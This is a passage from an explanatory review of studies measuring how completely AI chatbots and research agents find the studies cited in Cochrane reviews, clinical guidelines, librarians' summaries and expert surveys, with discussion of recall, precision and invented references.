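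Elicit reports much better results for a later version. *Evaluating Elicit's Systematic Literature Review Capabilities* (Prasad, May 2026), published on the company's blog, gives a search recall of 95% across 994 Cochrane reviews. Search recall covers only the first step, before any screening, so it can't be compared with the recall of a finished list of citations. The comparable figure from Lau and Golder's test is about 53%, since Elicit retrieved 104 of the 195 included studies. The sample of reviews is large, but the company was testing its own product, so the result needs an independent check.

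### Twenty Cochrane reviews and 720 answers

All the tests from 2025 and 2026 described so far, apart from Elicit's own, used at least one source set that the researchers had helped to compile. This gave them access to the raw data and made doubtful matches easy to judge, but it also meant that they chose the topic and marked chatbots against their own work. Liu and colleagues instead used the 20 eligible reviews from two 2026 issues of the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, all published after the chatbots' training data ended. The reviews covered drugs, surgery, bedside care, nutrition, exercise, behavioural treatment and telehealth.

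Liu and colleagues wrote three versions of each question that differed only in how the user introduced herself. In the example about weight-loss medicine, she is the patient, a clinician who treats such patients, or a researcher studying the medicines. The team entered each version into each chatbot four times, each time in a new session with no history, which produced the 720 answers. The chatbots could search the web, but the team left their deep research modes off to see what an ordinary user would get.

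Mean recall was 63.1% for ChatGPT, 37.0% for Claude and 17.3% for Gemini. Apart from the length of the lists, these differences are hard to explain. General ability doesn't seem to be the cause, because the three models scored between 41% and 44% without web access on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and ChatGPT's model scored lowest. Liu and colleagues can't tell whether the cause is the training data, the search system or the way the models reason, because the companies don't disclose enough.

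Individual answers also varied widely around the averages. ChatGPT's recall had a standard deviation of 29.5 percentage points, so many of its answers were far above or below 63%. The patient cannot tell from the answer whether the chatbot does well on her question.

### Does it matter who asks?

Recall was 36.1% for the patient, 38.6% for the clinician and 42.8% for the researcher. The 6.8-point gap between researcher and patient is statistically significant (confidence interval 4.6 to 9.1) but small, equal to one and a half studies in a review of average size. Switching from Gemini to ChatGPT changed recall by nearly seven times as much.

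The chatbots named more studies for researchers but probably didn't give them a different kind of evidence. The share of named studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included was about the same for all three roles. Of the 328 included studies that appeared in at least one answer, 234 appeared for every role, 43 only for the researcher and four only for the patient.

Liu and colleagues kept the wording almost identical so that any difference would come from the stated role. Real patients write differently from researchers. They may leave out the name of the drug, describe a worry instead of asking a question, or never ask for primary studies. The 6.8-point difference therefore measures the effect of one introductory sentence, and the difference between what real patients and researchers receive could be larger.

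### Does asking again help?

Chatbots returned most of the same included studies when a prompt was repeated. If the repeated lists are equally long, the Jaccard similarities imply that two answers to the same prompt shared about 89% of their included studies for ChatGPT, 76% for Claude and 72% for Gemini. The stated role had almost no effect on this consistency, with Jaccard similarities from 0.64 to 0.67.

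Because the answers vary, a patient who asks several times collects more of the evidence. Of the 328 included studies that appeared in at least one answer, 303 appeared in ChatGPT's answers, 236 in Claude's and 119 in Gemini's. Only 107 appeared in the answers of all three. Claude and Gemini together added just 25 studies to those ChatGPT found.

The other 114 of the 442 included studies, about a quarter, did not appear in any answer. If chatbots left out studies at random, 36 attempts should have found almost all of them. Some studies are evidently much less likely to appear than others.

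### Which trials do chatbots leave out?

Liu and colleagues compared the 114 studies that never appeared with the 328 that did. The missing studies were smaller (a median of 97 participants against 195), older (median year 2009 against 2014), and less often cited (2.33 times a year against 5.50).

These properties tend to go together. A large trial is likely to attract more citations, so a simple comparison can't show which property matters. The researchers therefore used logistic regression, a method that estimates how each property relates to an outcome when the others stay the same. The outcome was whether a study appeared in at least one of the 36 answers. The method works with odds:

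odds = probability that the study appears ÷ probability that it does not

Each doubling of a trial's sample size raised its odds of appearing by 50% (confidence interval 24% to 81%). The probability rises by less than 50%. If a trial with 100 participants had a 50% probability of appearing, or odds of 1, an otherwise similar trial with 200 participants would have odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%. With 800 participants, which is three doublings, the odds would be about 3.4 and the probability 77%.

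Sample size was the only property with a clear effect. More frequently cited papers also had higher odds, but the confidence interval just included no effect. This result is inconclusive, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding that language models favour papers that are already highly cited.

Liu and colleagues had complete data for their regression on only 330 of the 442 studies, mostly because Semantic Scholar lacked citation or access records for the others. Studies without these records may well be the obscure ones that chatbots are most likely to miss. The outcome also combines all three chatbots, and ChatGPT found 303 of the 328 studies that appeared, so the result describes ChatGPT more than Claude or Gemini. Together, the four properties explain only a modest part of the difference between studies that appeared and those that did not.

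The regression also doesn't show why larger trials appear more often. Search systems may rank famous trials higher, or the training data may mention them more. A chatbot may also treat a large sample as a sign of stronger evidence. Or trial size may only be correlated with something the researchers didn't measure, such as the prominence of the journal. A list that favors large trials is less harmful to the patient than a random list of the same length, because large trials give more precise results. But she could miss a small trial that is the only one done in people like her.

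The evidence that paywalls cause chatbots to miss studies is weak, although both Paris and colleagues and Romanov and colleagues suggest this explanation. In the regression, free access made no clear difference to the odds, but the interval was wide enough to include a moderate effect in either direction. Lau and Golder found that 51 of the 76 studies Elicit missed, despite their being in Semantic Scholar, were free to read. In 2023, Chelli and colleagues also found no significant preference for free articles. They did find a preference for American authors, who had written 33% of GPT-4's real references but only 16.5% of the studies in the reviews. That finding comes from a single medical topic, and Liu and colleagues list the authors' country among the factors that still need study.

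### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Leading chatbots now invent references much less often than they did. GPT-4 invented more than a quarter of its references in 2023, but chatbots invented almost none in the tests by Paris and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. One likely reason is that the newer systems look papers up, whereas the chatbots of 2023 relied largely on their training. Web access does not always prevent invented references, though. In February 2025, a version of Gemini with search gave Sollini and colleagues 30 invented papers and no correct ones.

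The improvement also depends on the system. Five of the seven agents that Romanov and colleagues tested, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, invented no references in any run. The other two came from Chinese developers. Qwen3.7-Plus invented 27 of the 60 different papers it cited, and GLM-5.2 invented 20 of 69. Almost all of Qwen's remaining references had a wrong author, year or journal, and only two of the 60 were free of errors. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* also reports invented citations from every AI tool it tested except OpenEvidence, which is built for medical questions.

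Omission has not disappeared in the same way. The table gives the best result from each study that tested finished lists, along with the list length for the system that achieved it.

| Study | Gold source set | Request | Articles or studies listed | Best recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelli and colleagues | 11 reviews, 109 studies | Trials that meet the review's criteria | 11 per review | 13.7% |
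| Bencze and colleagues | 1 manual search, 23 articles | Deep research with keywords and criteria | 13 | 47.8% |
| Lau and Golder | 4 reviews, 41 to 56 studies each | Question and screening criteria | 30 to 78 | 39.5% |
| Sollini and colleagues | 1 review, 18 studies | PubMed search with criteria and follow-up prompts | 13 | 72.2% |
| Paris and colleagues | 5 reviews, 17 to 54 articles each | All publications on the topic | 3 to 13 | 41% |
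| Romanov and colleagues | 1 review, 19 articles | Up to 20 articles from before 2005 | 21 | 53.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 reviews, 22 studies on average | Primary studies, no number given | 16 | 63.1% |

Some of the rise from 14% to 63% in the last column must be real, because when a chatbot invents a quarter of its references, that quarter can't match any of a review's studies. But recall also depends heavily on the test, even for the same chatbot. GPT-5.5 had a recall of 63.1% on Cochrane reviews and 38.9% on calcium binding, in papers that appeared within weeks of each other. The lower figure came from its deep research mode, which is meant to search more thoroughly. Gemini's recall fell from 72% in April 2025 to 16% and 17% in the two 2026 studies of medical reviews. The model may have become worse, but a more likely explanation is that in 2025 it was in deep research mode, with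 the review's full criteria and a topic that had only 18 studies, while in 2026 it was answering broader prompts in its ordinary mode and named only a handful of papers each time.

The calculations also differ, as Chelli and colleagues pooled all 109 studies, whereas Liu and colleagues averaged over answers. Tests with a single review could average only over repeated runs, and some had only one run. Liu and colleagues note that their recall was higher than in several earlier evaluations. In one of these, the best of six systems found five of 14 studies, and in another, one chatbot found one of 24 trials and a second found two. They attribute the difference partly to newer models and partly to their own prompts, which explicitly asked for a list of primary studies.

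Slides from the US National Academies, an advisory body on science, summarise 18 studies of AI searching that covered 22 tools. The literature search was last run in October 2025. Median recall was 17%, but results ranged from 0% to 97%. Even with 18 studies, the median is a poor guide to how any particular tool performs, and a few more studies on easy or difficult topics could change it substantially.

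To measure progress, researchers would have to give old and new models the same questions and score them against the same set. Sollini and colleagues came closest, running their test in February 2025 and again two months later. ChatGPT went from eight correct papers and ten invented ones to nine correct and none invented. Gemini went from no correct papers to 13, but the team had switched to both a newer model and its deep research mode. DeepSeek R1's results also changed, although it had received no major update between the two rounds. It listed five correct papers, 25 that did not meet the criteria and three invented ones in February, then only two papers, both correct, in April. If results can vary that much without a major update, one run per round is too few to separate progress from chance.

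## What do comparisons with clinical guidelines find?

Most studies that test chatbots against clinical guidelines compare the advice, not the sources. Researchers turn a guideline's recommendations into questions, ask a chatbot and judge whether each answer agrees with the panel. If a patient with high blood pressure asks about weight-loss medicine, the chatbot could agree with the guideline but cite only a pharmacy's website. That answer would score well on agreement but badly on recall of the panel's sources. Another answer could score well on recall by citing every trial the panel relied on, yet reach the opposite conclusion.

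### Agreement with the advice

*Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* (Rossettini, Bargeri and colleagues, 2025) tested six chatbots on lumbosacral radicular pain, which spreads from the lower back along a nerve into the leg. The study based its questions on nine recommendations on which at least 80% of the relevant guidelines agreed, and asked each question three times. Two reviewers classified the answers as "should do", "could do", "do not do" or "uncertain" and compared them with the guidelines.

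Rossettini and colleagues compared six chatbots' answers to nine questions with clinical guidelines, but did not examine what the chatbots cited. Perplexity matched the guidelines on six questions (67%), Copilot on four (44%), and ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Claude on three each (33%). Gemini matched on five of the eight questions it answered (63%). It gave no answer about cannabis, and counting that as a mismatch would lower its score to 56%. Some mismatches were mild. For example, all six chatbots said that patients should exercise, while the guidelines said only that they could. The paper dates its ChatGPT-4o queries to 1 April 2024, six weeks before OpenAI released that model, so either the date or the model's name must be wrong.

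Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, also checked the sources that models cited, but not whether the guidelines cited the same ones. They wrote 130 questions from 13 American neurology guidelines. GPT-4o gave correct advice in 60% of its answers, and in 87% when it could search a store containing the guidelines. One rater looked up the cited sources and accepted them if their details were right and they were at least partly helpful. By that standard, 56% of GPT-4o's answers had acceptable sources without the store and 68% with it.

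Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, came closer to comparing sources. They turned 70 recommendations from four guidelines of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (AAOS) into questions. Five graders each put all 70 questions to ChatGPT and asked for references. The graders checked the resulting 2,736 references against PubMed and found 49.3% correct in every detail. They classed 7.1% as fabricated, but ChatGPT may have invented fewer, because their definition includes real studies that PubMed doesn't index. The graders had reviewed the guidelines beforehand, but they didn't compare ChatGPT's references with the guidelines' own.

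Direct comparisons with clinical guidelines are rare. A brief search of PubMed, preprints and the web in October 2026 found only two, though a fuller search might find more. There is also little research on tools for guideline developers. Altammami and colleagues' review of guideline automation found six studies of automated searching and screening. One tool had 88% precision and 40% recall when it answered clinical questions, much like the accurate but incomplete lists that chatbots produce.

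### Good advice from other sources

The smaller of the two direct comparisons is *Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations for Anterior Cruciate Ligament* (Ohlsen, Pirkle and colleagues, 2025). In April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT and Gemini 11 questions about knee injuries from two AAOS guidelines, including whether a surgeon should repair or reconstruct a torn ligament. ChatGPT's answers agreed with nine of the recommendations and Gemini's with eight. The paper states that neither chatbot contradicted a strong recommendation, but its table shows that Gemini contradicted the strong recommendation on early surgery.

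ChatGPT cited no studies. Gemini cited 25 PubMed articles, and 23 of them properly supported its statements. Neither guideline cited any of the 25, so Gemini's recall and precision were both zero, even though its advice was mostly right.

Gemini cited fewer than three articles per question, so its recall could not have been high. Its precision was also zero, which a short list doesn't explain. Gemini may have cited articles newer than the guideline on ligament injuries, which dates from 2022, or reviews where the panel cited trials. Ohlsen and colleagues don't report the dates or types of the 25 articles, and they asked each question only once.

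Different sources can still lead to similar advice. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Platforms to Support Searches in Evidence Synthesis Studies*, the methodology committee of the European Academy of Allergy and Clinical Immunology tested this by repeating a published systematic review's calculations with only the studies that AI platforms had found. In its main case study, the results and the certainty of the evidence were similar to the original. The committee concluded that the missing studies would probably have had little effect on a guideline panel's view of benefits and harms.

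### MedProbeBench

The larger comparison, *MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, April 2026), had 17 AI systems write entries on 50 tumours and compared them with the WHO Classification of Tumours, a World Health Organization reference work that defines each tumour and explains how to diagnose it. Ten of the systems were language models with a search tool, and seven were deep research agents. For each entry, the system received the tumour's name, a list of section headings and instructions to support every claim with original research from peer-reviewed journals.

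An AI model split the WHO entries into 5,133 claims, of which 2,203 (43%) carry at least one citation. Most of the uncited claims are definitions or descriptions, such as disease codes and what the tumour looks like. The researchers split the systems' entries the same way so they could compare both content and sources.

They scored the sources with a measure called Search Effectiveness, which combines recall of the WHO references with a score for quantity:

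quantity = references the system cited ÷ WHO references (or 1, if the system cited more)

Search Effectiveness = 0.6 × recall + 0.4 × quantity

The software matches references section by section. If a system cites a study under prognosis and the WHO entry cites it only under epidemiology, the study doesn't count as a match.

The best system was MiroThinker-v1.5-pro, an open-source deep research agent, with a score of 0.496. The score combines recall with quantity, and a system can earn up to 0.4 from quantity alone, without matching a single reference. The paper doesn't report recall separately, but the formula implies that it was between 16% and 49.6%. The lower limit assumes that quantity had its highest possible value of 1, which would make recall (0.496 − 0.4) ÷ 0.6, or 16%. The upper limit assumes that recall and quantity were equal, because recall can't exceed quantity when each reference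 the system cites can match only one WHO reference.

Suppose a WHO entry has 125 references. A system that cites 125 papers, 20 of which are among those references, scores 0.496. A system that cites 62 papers, all of which are among the references, gets the same score. Precision is 16% for the first list and 100% for the second.

The table shows the same calculation for seven of the systems. Citation consistency is the share of a system's claims whose linked source passed an AI judge's check. The last column gives the share of the WHO claims that also appeared in the system's text.

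| System | Search Effectiveness | Possible recall | Citation consistency | WHO claims reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-v1.5-pro | 0.496 | 16–50% | 96% | 45% |
| MiroThinker-v1.5 | 0.483 | 14–48% | 95% | 43% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 0.450 | 8–45% | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 0.405 | 1–41% | 69% | 35% |
| Baichuan-M3-Plus with search | 0.269 | 0–27% | 97% | 28% |
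| o4-mini Deep Research | 0.254 | 0–25% | 91% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) with search | 0.099 | 0–10% | 44% | 32% |

These ranges are too wide to rank most of the systems by recall. MiroThinker-v1.5-pro scored much higher than o4-mini, but it could have found only 16% of the WHO references while o4-mini could have found 25%. Twelve of the 17 systems scored below 0.4, so each must have cited fewer references than the WHO on at least some tumours. Each system wrote each entry only once, so the variation in scores between runs is unknown.

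True recall may be even lower than the ranges suggest, because the matching rule is loose. The AI judge received excerpts from two web pages and matched them if both discussed the same "study, dataset, method, system, or phenomenon". In an entry about one tumour, almost every reference concerns the same phenomenon, so two unrelated studies of patient survival could count as a match. Liu, Shen and colleagues had medical experts check the judge's decisions on citation consistency but don't report a similar check of the matched references.

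Citation consistency was much higher than source overlap for most systems. Baichuan-M3-Plus, a medical model, had a consistent citation for 97% of the claims it linked to a source, but it found at most 27% of the WHO references. Both can be true because a system can write a sentence and find a paper that supports it without finding the one the WHO authors chose. o4-mini reproduced almost as many WHO claims as the best system but scored roughly half as high on sources.

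The 97% needs some caution, however. It excludes claims without a usable link, so a system isn't penalized for leaving a claim unsourced. The paper also defines consistency in two ways. In the main text, the source only has to be on the same topic as the claim or a closely related one, but the judge's instructions in the appendix require the source to support the claim and say that overlap in topic isn't enough. The experts' check used the stricter standard, and the judge agreed with them well on 200 pairs of claims and sources (Cohen's kappa 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

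The WHO entries, which Liu, Shen and colleagues call clinical guidelines, differ from the guidelines that panels write to advise on treatment. None of the 20 section types is about treatment, and only 100 of the 5,133 claims are. Nearly half of all the claims are plain facts, such as where a tumour occurs. MedProbeBench therefore tests whether AI systems find the literature behind descriptions of tumours. Its results may not carry over to the patient's question about weight-loss medicine, where the most important sources would be trials.

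### Can models name the guideline?

A chatbot could also direct the patient to the guideline itself. Without a search, it has to recall which guideline contains the advice. Tan, Dai and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with a benchmark called CPGBench, described in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. For each recommendation, an AI model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies it.

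Given these conversations, eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025 identified the recommendation in 71.1% to 89.6% of cases, depending on the model. They gave the correct title of the guideline in only 3.6% to 29.7% of cases, with GPT-5 doing so most often. In another test, the models had to continue a conversation that stopped just before the clinician's advice. Their replies followed the guideline in 21.8% to 63.2% of cases, and GPT-5 again did best.

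The title scores measure memory, because the titles don't appear in the conversations. A chatbot that searches the web would probably do better. The test may also be too strict, since a model could name an earlier edition that contains the same advice and still fail.

The title scores also depended on where a guideline came from. Most models did better on guidelines from the UK, the US and the WHO than on others. GPT-5 scored highest in most regions, but not in mainland China. Tan and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek and Qwen, both developed there, had training better suited to Chinese guidelines. Four of the eight models never correctly named a guideline from the European Society of Neurogastroenterology and Motility, a much smaller body than the WHO.

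CPGBench also provides evidence that a model can agree with a guideline it has never read. Tan and colleagues examined 20 cases in which GPT-4o followed a recommendation that appeared after its release. One guideline from August 2024 recommended yearly flu vaccination for almost everyone aged six months or older, but so had the edition from two years earlier. In another case, the AI judge was too lenient and gave GPT-4o credit for mentioning immunotherapy in general, although the guideline recommended a particular drug, tebentafusp. The judge's scores otherwise agreed reasonably well with those of clinicians (Cohen's kappa 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the task).

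### How good a standard is a guideline bibliography?

A guideline's bibliography carries the authority of a professional body, and some of its references support decisions that patients and clinicians face. An evaluator could also draw dozens of questions from one guideline, whereas most systematic reviews address only one narrow question. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* counts 2,296 recommendations in 66 guidelines, or about 35 each.

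An authoritative panel may not have searched the literature thoroughly, though. Only 79% of those 66 guidelines reported a systematic search, and the study found full search strategies in just 42%.

Panels also sometimes leave out evidence they could have used. *Evidence in dentistry guidelines*, an older study, identifies 46 guidelines that could have cited existing systematic reviews, of which only 13 did. The other panels may not have known about the reviews or may have preferred sources that suited their advice. In either case, an AI that cited the missing reviews would score lower on precision.

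Guideline reference lists mix evidence with background reading, which makes recall hard to interpret. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* includes an analysis of 22 UK cancer guidelines with 5,627 references, an average of 256 each. An answer with 12 citations could include at most 5% of a list that size, even if the patient had asked about only one treatment. The researchers started with 31 guidelines, but five had no reference list, one cited no journal articles and three had references in a format their software couldn't read.

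Even a reference placed next to a recommendation may be weak evidence for it. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* examines 114 causal statements in diabetes guidelines. The median statement had one original study behind it. For 54 statements (47%), the researchers found no cited study that effectively supported the statement, because the studies either addressed something else or made a weaker causal claim than the guideline did. If an AI cites a better study for the same statement and that study isn't in the guideline's bibliography, the comparison counts it as out of set.

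Guidelines are also limited by their national scope. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, for example, compares chatbots' advice with a German guideline on hip replacement. A guideline panel writes for its own country's health system and may leave out research on treatments its hospitals don't offer. Panels in other countries may cite different evidence on the same question, so an AI's score can depend on which guideline the evaluator picked.

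A chatbot that cites the guideline itself gets no credit, because a guideline doesn't appear in its own bibliography. This may happen often. *Utility of large language models as information tools for nursing care* tested chatbots on questions about gout, and guidelines made up 11 of ChatGPT's 23 citations and 8 of DeepSeek's 21 valid ones. Evaluators could report such citations separately, since a patient may find a guideline more useful than the trials behind it.

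### Keeping only the references behind recommendations

An evaluator can remove most of the background reading by keeping only references that support graded recommendations. This requires a guideline that rates the strength of each recommendation and the quality of its evidence. Major European and American cardiology guidelines usually have tables with both ratings, but *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* excluded 13 of 89 such guidelines because they lacked these tables or had fewer than 20 recommendations. *Can you trust clinical practice guidelines for laparoscopic surgery?*, a review of guidelines on keyhole surgery, excluded 47 of 110, most of them because the grading system was missing or unclear.

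The evaluator then lists the studies that the panel cites as evidence for each recommendation, leaving out recommendations that rest only on expert opinion. Ohlsen and colleagues did this by choosing questions only from recommendations that the AAOS rated strong or moderate. If the panel cites a systematic review, the evaluator should also accept the trials included in it, so that an AI that cites them directly gets credit. Two people should make these decisions separately, because it isn't always clear which reference belongs to which statement. In the diabetes guidelines, 26% of the causal statements had no reference directly after them.

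*Inadequate Harms Reporting Among Randomized Controlled Trials Cited as Supporting Evidence* isolates the randomised trials behind the recommendations in the AAOS guideline on hip fractures, to check how well they report harms. Bernstein and colleagues used questions from the same guideline, so someone with both the list of trials and ChatGPT's citations could compare them without building a new set.

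The filter makes recall much easier to interpret. If 15 of a guideline's 256 references support its recommendation on weight-loss medicine, the highest recall a list of 12 can reach rises from 5% to 80%. With only 15 studies, however, each hit changes recall by almost seven percentage points, so the evaluator needs many recommendations for a stable average. The filter also can't add studies that the panel overlooked. For the 33 dentistry guidelines that cited no systematic reviews, the filtered set would still contain none.

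## What do comparisons with librarians' work and expert surveys find?

Medical librarians search the literature for clinicians as part of their job, so their work is a natural comparison for a chatbot's. In *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* (Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of the Medical Library Association*), a team of medical information scientists at Vanderbilt University Medical Center answered 45 clinical questions, put the same questions to five chatbots and compared the content of the answers. Medical information scientists are librarians who both search for evidence and summarise it. The team left the sources for a later analysis.

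The questions came from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, because the hospital's own questions could not go into public chatbots. Each chatbot generated five questions on treatment, five on prognosis and five on the causes of disease. The team replaced eight unsuitable ones, including a question about people with type 2 diabetes whose long-term blood sugar was normal at diagnosis. Four information scientists then searched PubMed, discussed one another's searches and wrote a summary of the evidence for each question. Such summaries had previously taken the team about eight hours each on average.

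Between January and April 2025, a colleague put each question to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Grok and told them to answer as a medical librarian would. The chatbots then reduced all the answers, including the human ones, to short lists of main points. Pairs of information scientists checked these lists and compared each chatbot's points with their colleague's.

| Comparison with the information scientist's answer | Chatbot answers | Share |
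|---|---|---|
| Full alignment | 47 | 20.9% |
| Partial: agreement on every shared point, with extra points in one or both answers | 151 | 67.1% |
| Partial: disagreement on one point | 26 | 11.6% |
| No alignment | 1 | 0.4% |

Of the five chatbots' 225 answers, 20.9% aligned fully with the information scientist's summary and 78.7% aligned partly. These figures, the ones usually reported, make the chatbots look worse than they were, because most of the partly aligned answers contradicted nothing in the summary. Only 27 answers (12%) contained any disagreement. The chatbots did not differ significantly from one another.

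The information scientists included extra points more often than the chatbots did, but their summaries were also much longer, averaging 1,668 words compared with 497 for Grok, the wordiest chatbot. As with recall, a shorter answer has less room for extra points. Blasingame and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of bias, because the judges knew which answer came from a chatbot and one judge in each pair had written the summary being compared.

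### Why the team didn't call its summaries a standard

In an earlier study, the same team used its summaries of evidence for questions from the hospital's clinicians as a gold standard, and 83.3% of GPT-4's answers included every element that the team considered critical. In the new study, no clinician had asked the questions or reviewed the summaries. Librarians normally talk to the person asking to find out what she needs to know. Without that conversation, Blasingame and colleagues did not want to assume that clinical experts would agree with their answers, so they measured how similar the answers were without judging which was correct.

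The single answer with no alignment supports their caution. That question was whether early ischaemic changes, the first signs of damage from a blocked blood supply to the brain, predict how well a patient functions after a stroke. ChatGPT cited a source that supported the opposite view to the information scientist's. Other chatbots reported that view as one of several in the literature. Judged against the summary, ChatGPT's answer would have been an error, although it may only have been one side of an open question.

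### Few studies compare the sources

Hardly any research scores a chatbot's citations against a librarian's list. The Vanderbilt team has published all its answers, and its 45 summaries contain full references, so other researchers could make the comparison without waiting for the team's analysis. They could easily calculate recall, but precision would mean little because each summary covers only selected studies, and a chatbot could cite a sound trial that the librarian had left out for brevity.

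Some research with librarians compares searches instead. In *Exploring ChatGPT's Potential in Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), Canadian health librarians each built two MEDLINE searches, one with ChatGPT's help and one without. This design can show whether ChatGPT is useful to a librarian, but patients who ask it for studies don't see a search strategy, so the design doesn't test the answers they get.

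A cardiology study comes closer, although it uses a group of systematic reviews as its standard. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* covers four topics and five tools: ChatGPT-5, PubMed, and the research assistants Consensus, Elicit and Scite. The reviews contributed 59 references. Together, the tools found 33 of them (56%) and missed the other 26. Because the 56% combines results from all five tools, including PubMed itself, a person who used only ChatGPT may have found far fewer. The tools returned 316 different articles in total, about one in ten of which was in the reviews.

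### Surveys of research on language models

Outside medicine, evaluators have used expert surveys. *TaxoBench* began with more than 200 surveys on large language models, kept those with a figure that divides the field into categories, then removed surveys with few citations or too broad a scope. The remaining 72 have 354.5 citations on average.

Each survey in *TaxoBench* contributed about 53 papers, though surveys often cite many more. *ReportBench*, which counts every reference in the main text, averages 153 per survey. The smaller *TaxoBench* sets are probably closer to what the survey authors considered central.

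The researchers gave each survey's topic to seven deep research agents and asked them to find the papers and arrange them in categories. OpenAI's o3 had the highest recall, at 20.92%, and Grok had the highest precision, at 29.35%, just ahead of o3 at 29.29%. Gemini's recall was 15.23% and Grok's 12.82%. Perplexity and the three Chinese agents, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao, each found less than 7% of the experts' papers.

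These recall figures pool the papers from all 72 surveys. If each survey counts equally, o3's recall rises slightly, to 22.14%. But its average over three runs was 17.76%, so the headline figure slightly overstates its recall.

Short lists explain some of the omissions. On average, o3 listed 35 papers, enough to cover at most about 67% of an average expert set. But Qwen's agent listed 43 papers, enough to cover about 80%, and its recall was only 4.35% because most of the papers it listed were not in the experts' sets.

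The researchers later tested three newer systems on the same surveys. This time they replaced each survey's title with a neutral description of its topic, because an agent that knows the title can find the survey itself. The table shows their results below those of the two original agents whose list lengths the researchers report. For the newer systems, the number of experts' papers found is approximate because it is recall multiplied by the average set size.

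| System | Papers listed | Experts' papers found (of about 53) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 11 | 20.92% | 29.29% |
| Qwen, original agent | 43 | 2 | 4.35% | 7.83% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66 | 11 | 20.89% | 18.71% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 13 | 23.75% | 13.73% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171 | 13 | 25.14% | 8.00% |

The best recall rose to 25.14% with Qwen3.8-Max, which listed 171 papers. It listed 136 more papers than o3 but found only about two more of the experts' papers. Its list was four times as long as the older Qwen agent's, with almost the same precision, so most of its large gain in recall came from listing more papers. None of the newer systems matched o3's F1 of 24.41%. The comparison between old and new systems is only rough because the researchers used the original agents through their ordinary web products and the newer ones through APIs, with a different prompt.

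### Ten citations against 153 references

For *ReportBench*, a language model read each survey and wrote a request to which that survey would be the ideal answer. Some requests were a single sentence, and others specified subtopics, methods or preferred journals. The researchers selected 100 requests and collected the agents' reports in July 2025.

OpenAI's Deep Research cited about ten sources per report, with a precision of 38.5% and a recall of 3.3%. Gemini's agent cited 32 sources, but its recall was only slightly higher, at 3.6%, and its precision was lower, at 14.5%.

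A recall of 3.3% is less poor than it looks, because ten citations can cover only about 6.5% of 153 references. OpenAI's o3 model powered both this agent and the one that reached 20.92% recall on *TaxoBench*, which listed more than three times as many papers and was scored against sets about a third of the size. Precision differed much less between the two tests. *ReportBench* treats recall as a secondary measure because many of a survey's references support the same statement and a report doesn't need all of them.

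### Why a survey is a weaker standard

Unlike a systematic review, an ordinary survey need not include its selection criteria or the reasons for leaving a paper out. If an agent cites a paper on how language models use software tools and the survey doesn't, the experts who wrote the survey may have thought the paper weak, had enough examples already, or never come across it. The reference list looks the same in all three cases.

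This affects precision most. *TaxoBench* concludes from Grok's 29.35% precision that "peripheral papers dominate the retrieved sets". The figure shows only that the survey authors didn't cite the other 71% of the papers Grok retrieved. Some may well be peripheral, but someone would have to read them to find out.

Recall is also harder to interpret. A survey author who wants to show that a technique is popular might cite any five of thirty similar papers. An agent that cites five others makes the same point but gets no credit. Omitting the paper that introduced the technique is much more serious than omitting one of these, but both benchmarks count every paper equally.

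This freedom of choice may be one reason why agents do so much worse on surveys than on Cochrane reviews. Strict criteria leave a chatbot fewer defensible alternatives, so its list is more likely to resemble the reviewers'. When Liu and colleagues compared ChatGPT with Cochrane reviews, its lists were long enough for a maximum recall of about 73%, and its actual recall was 63.1%. On *TaxoBench*, o3 could have reached about 67% but got 20.92%. The two tests used different models, but a weaker model is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the newer GPT-5.6 Sol listed more papers than an average expert set contains and still found less than a quarter of the experts' papers. The subject may matter too. Every survey in *TaxoBench* is about language models, and its researchers warn that the scores may not apply to other fields.

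### Short lists of approved sources

An evaluator can ask experts for a few sources that a good answer should use, instead of using a long reference list. *Dr. Bench* (2025) does this for 214 deep research agent tasks in ten fields, including health and sport. For each task, experts chose links to official or otherwise authoritative pages with original information needed for the answer. They excluded forums and blogs, and reviewers checked every link.

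An agent earns credit in two ways. An exact match means that it cited the approved page. A website match means that it cited a different page on the same site. The benchmark combines them into a bonus:

source bonus = 1 + 0.2 × (0.7 × exact share + 0.3 × website share)

The exact share is the proportion of approved links that the agent cited, so it is a form of recall. The website share is the number of website matches divided by the number of the agent's citations plus one. The bonus, which can range from 1 to 1.2, then multiplies a score for the report's quality and focus.

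Suppose experts approved four pages for the patient's question about weight-loss medicine. An agent cites nine sources, including one approved page and three other pages on the approved sites. Its exact share is 1 ÷ 4, or 25%, and its website share is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. The bonus is 1 + 0.2 × (0.175 + 0.09), or 1.053.

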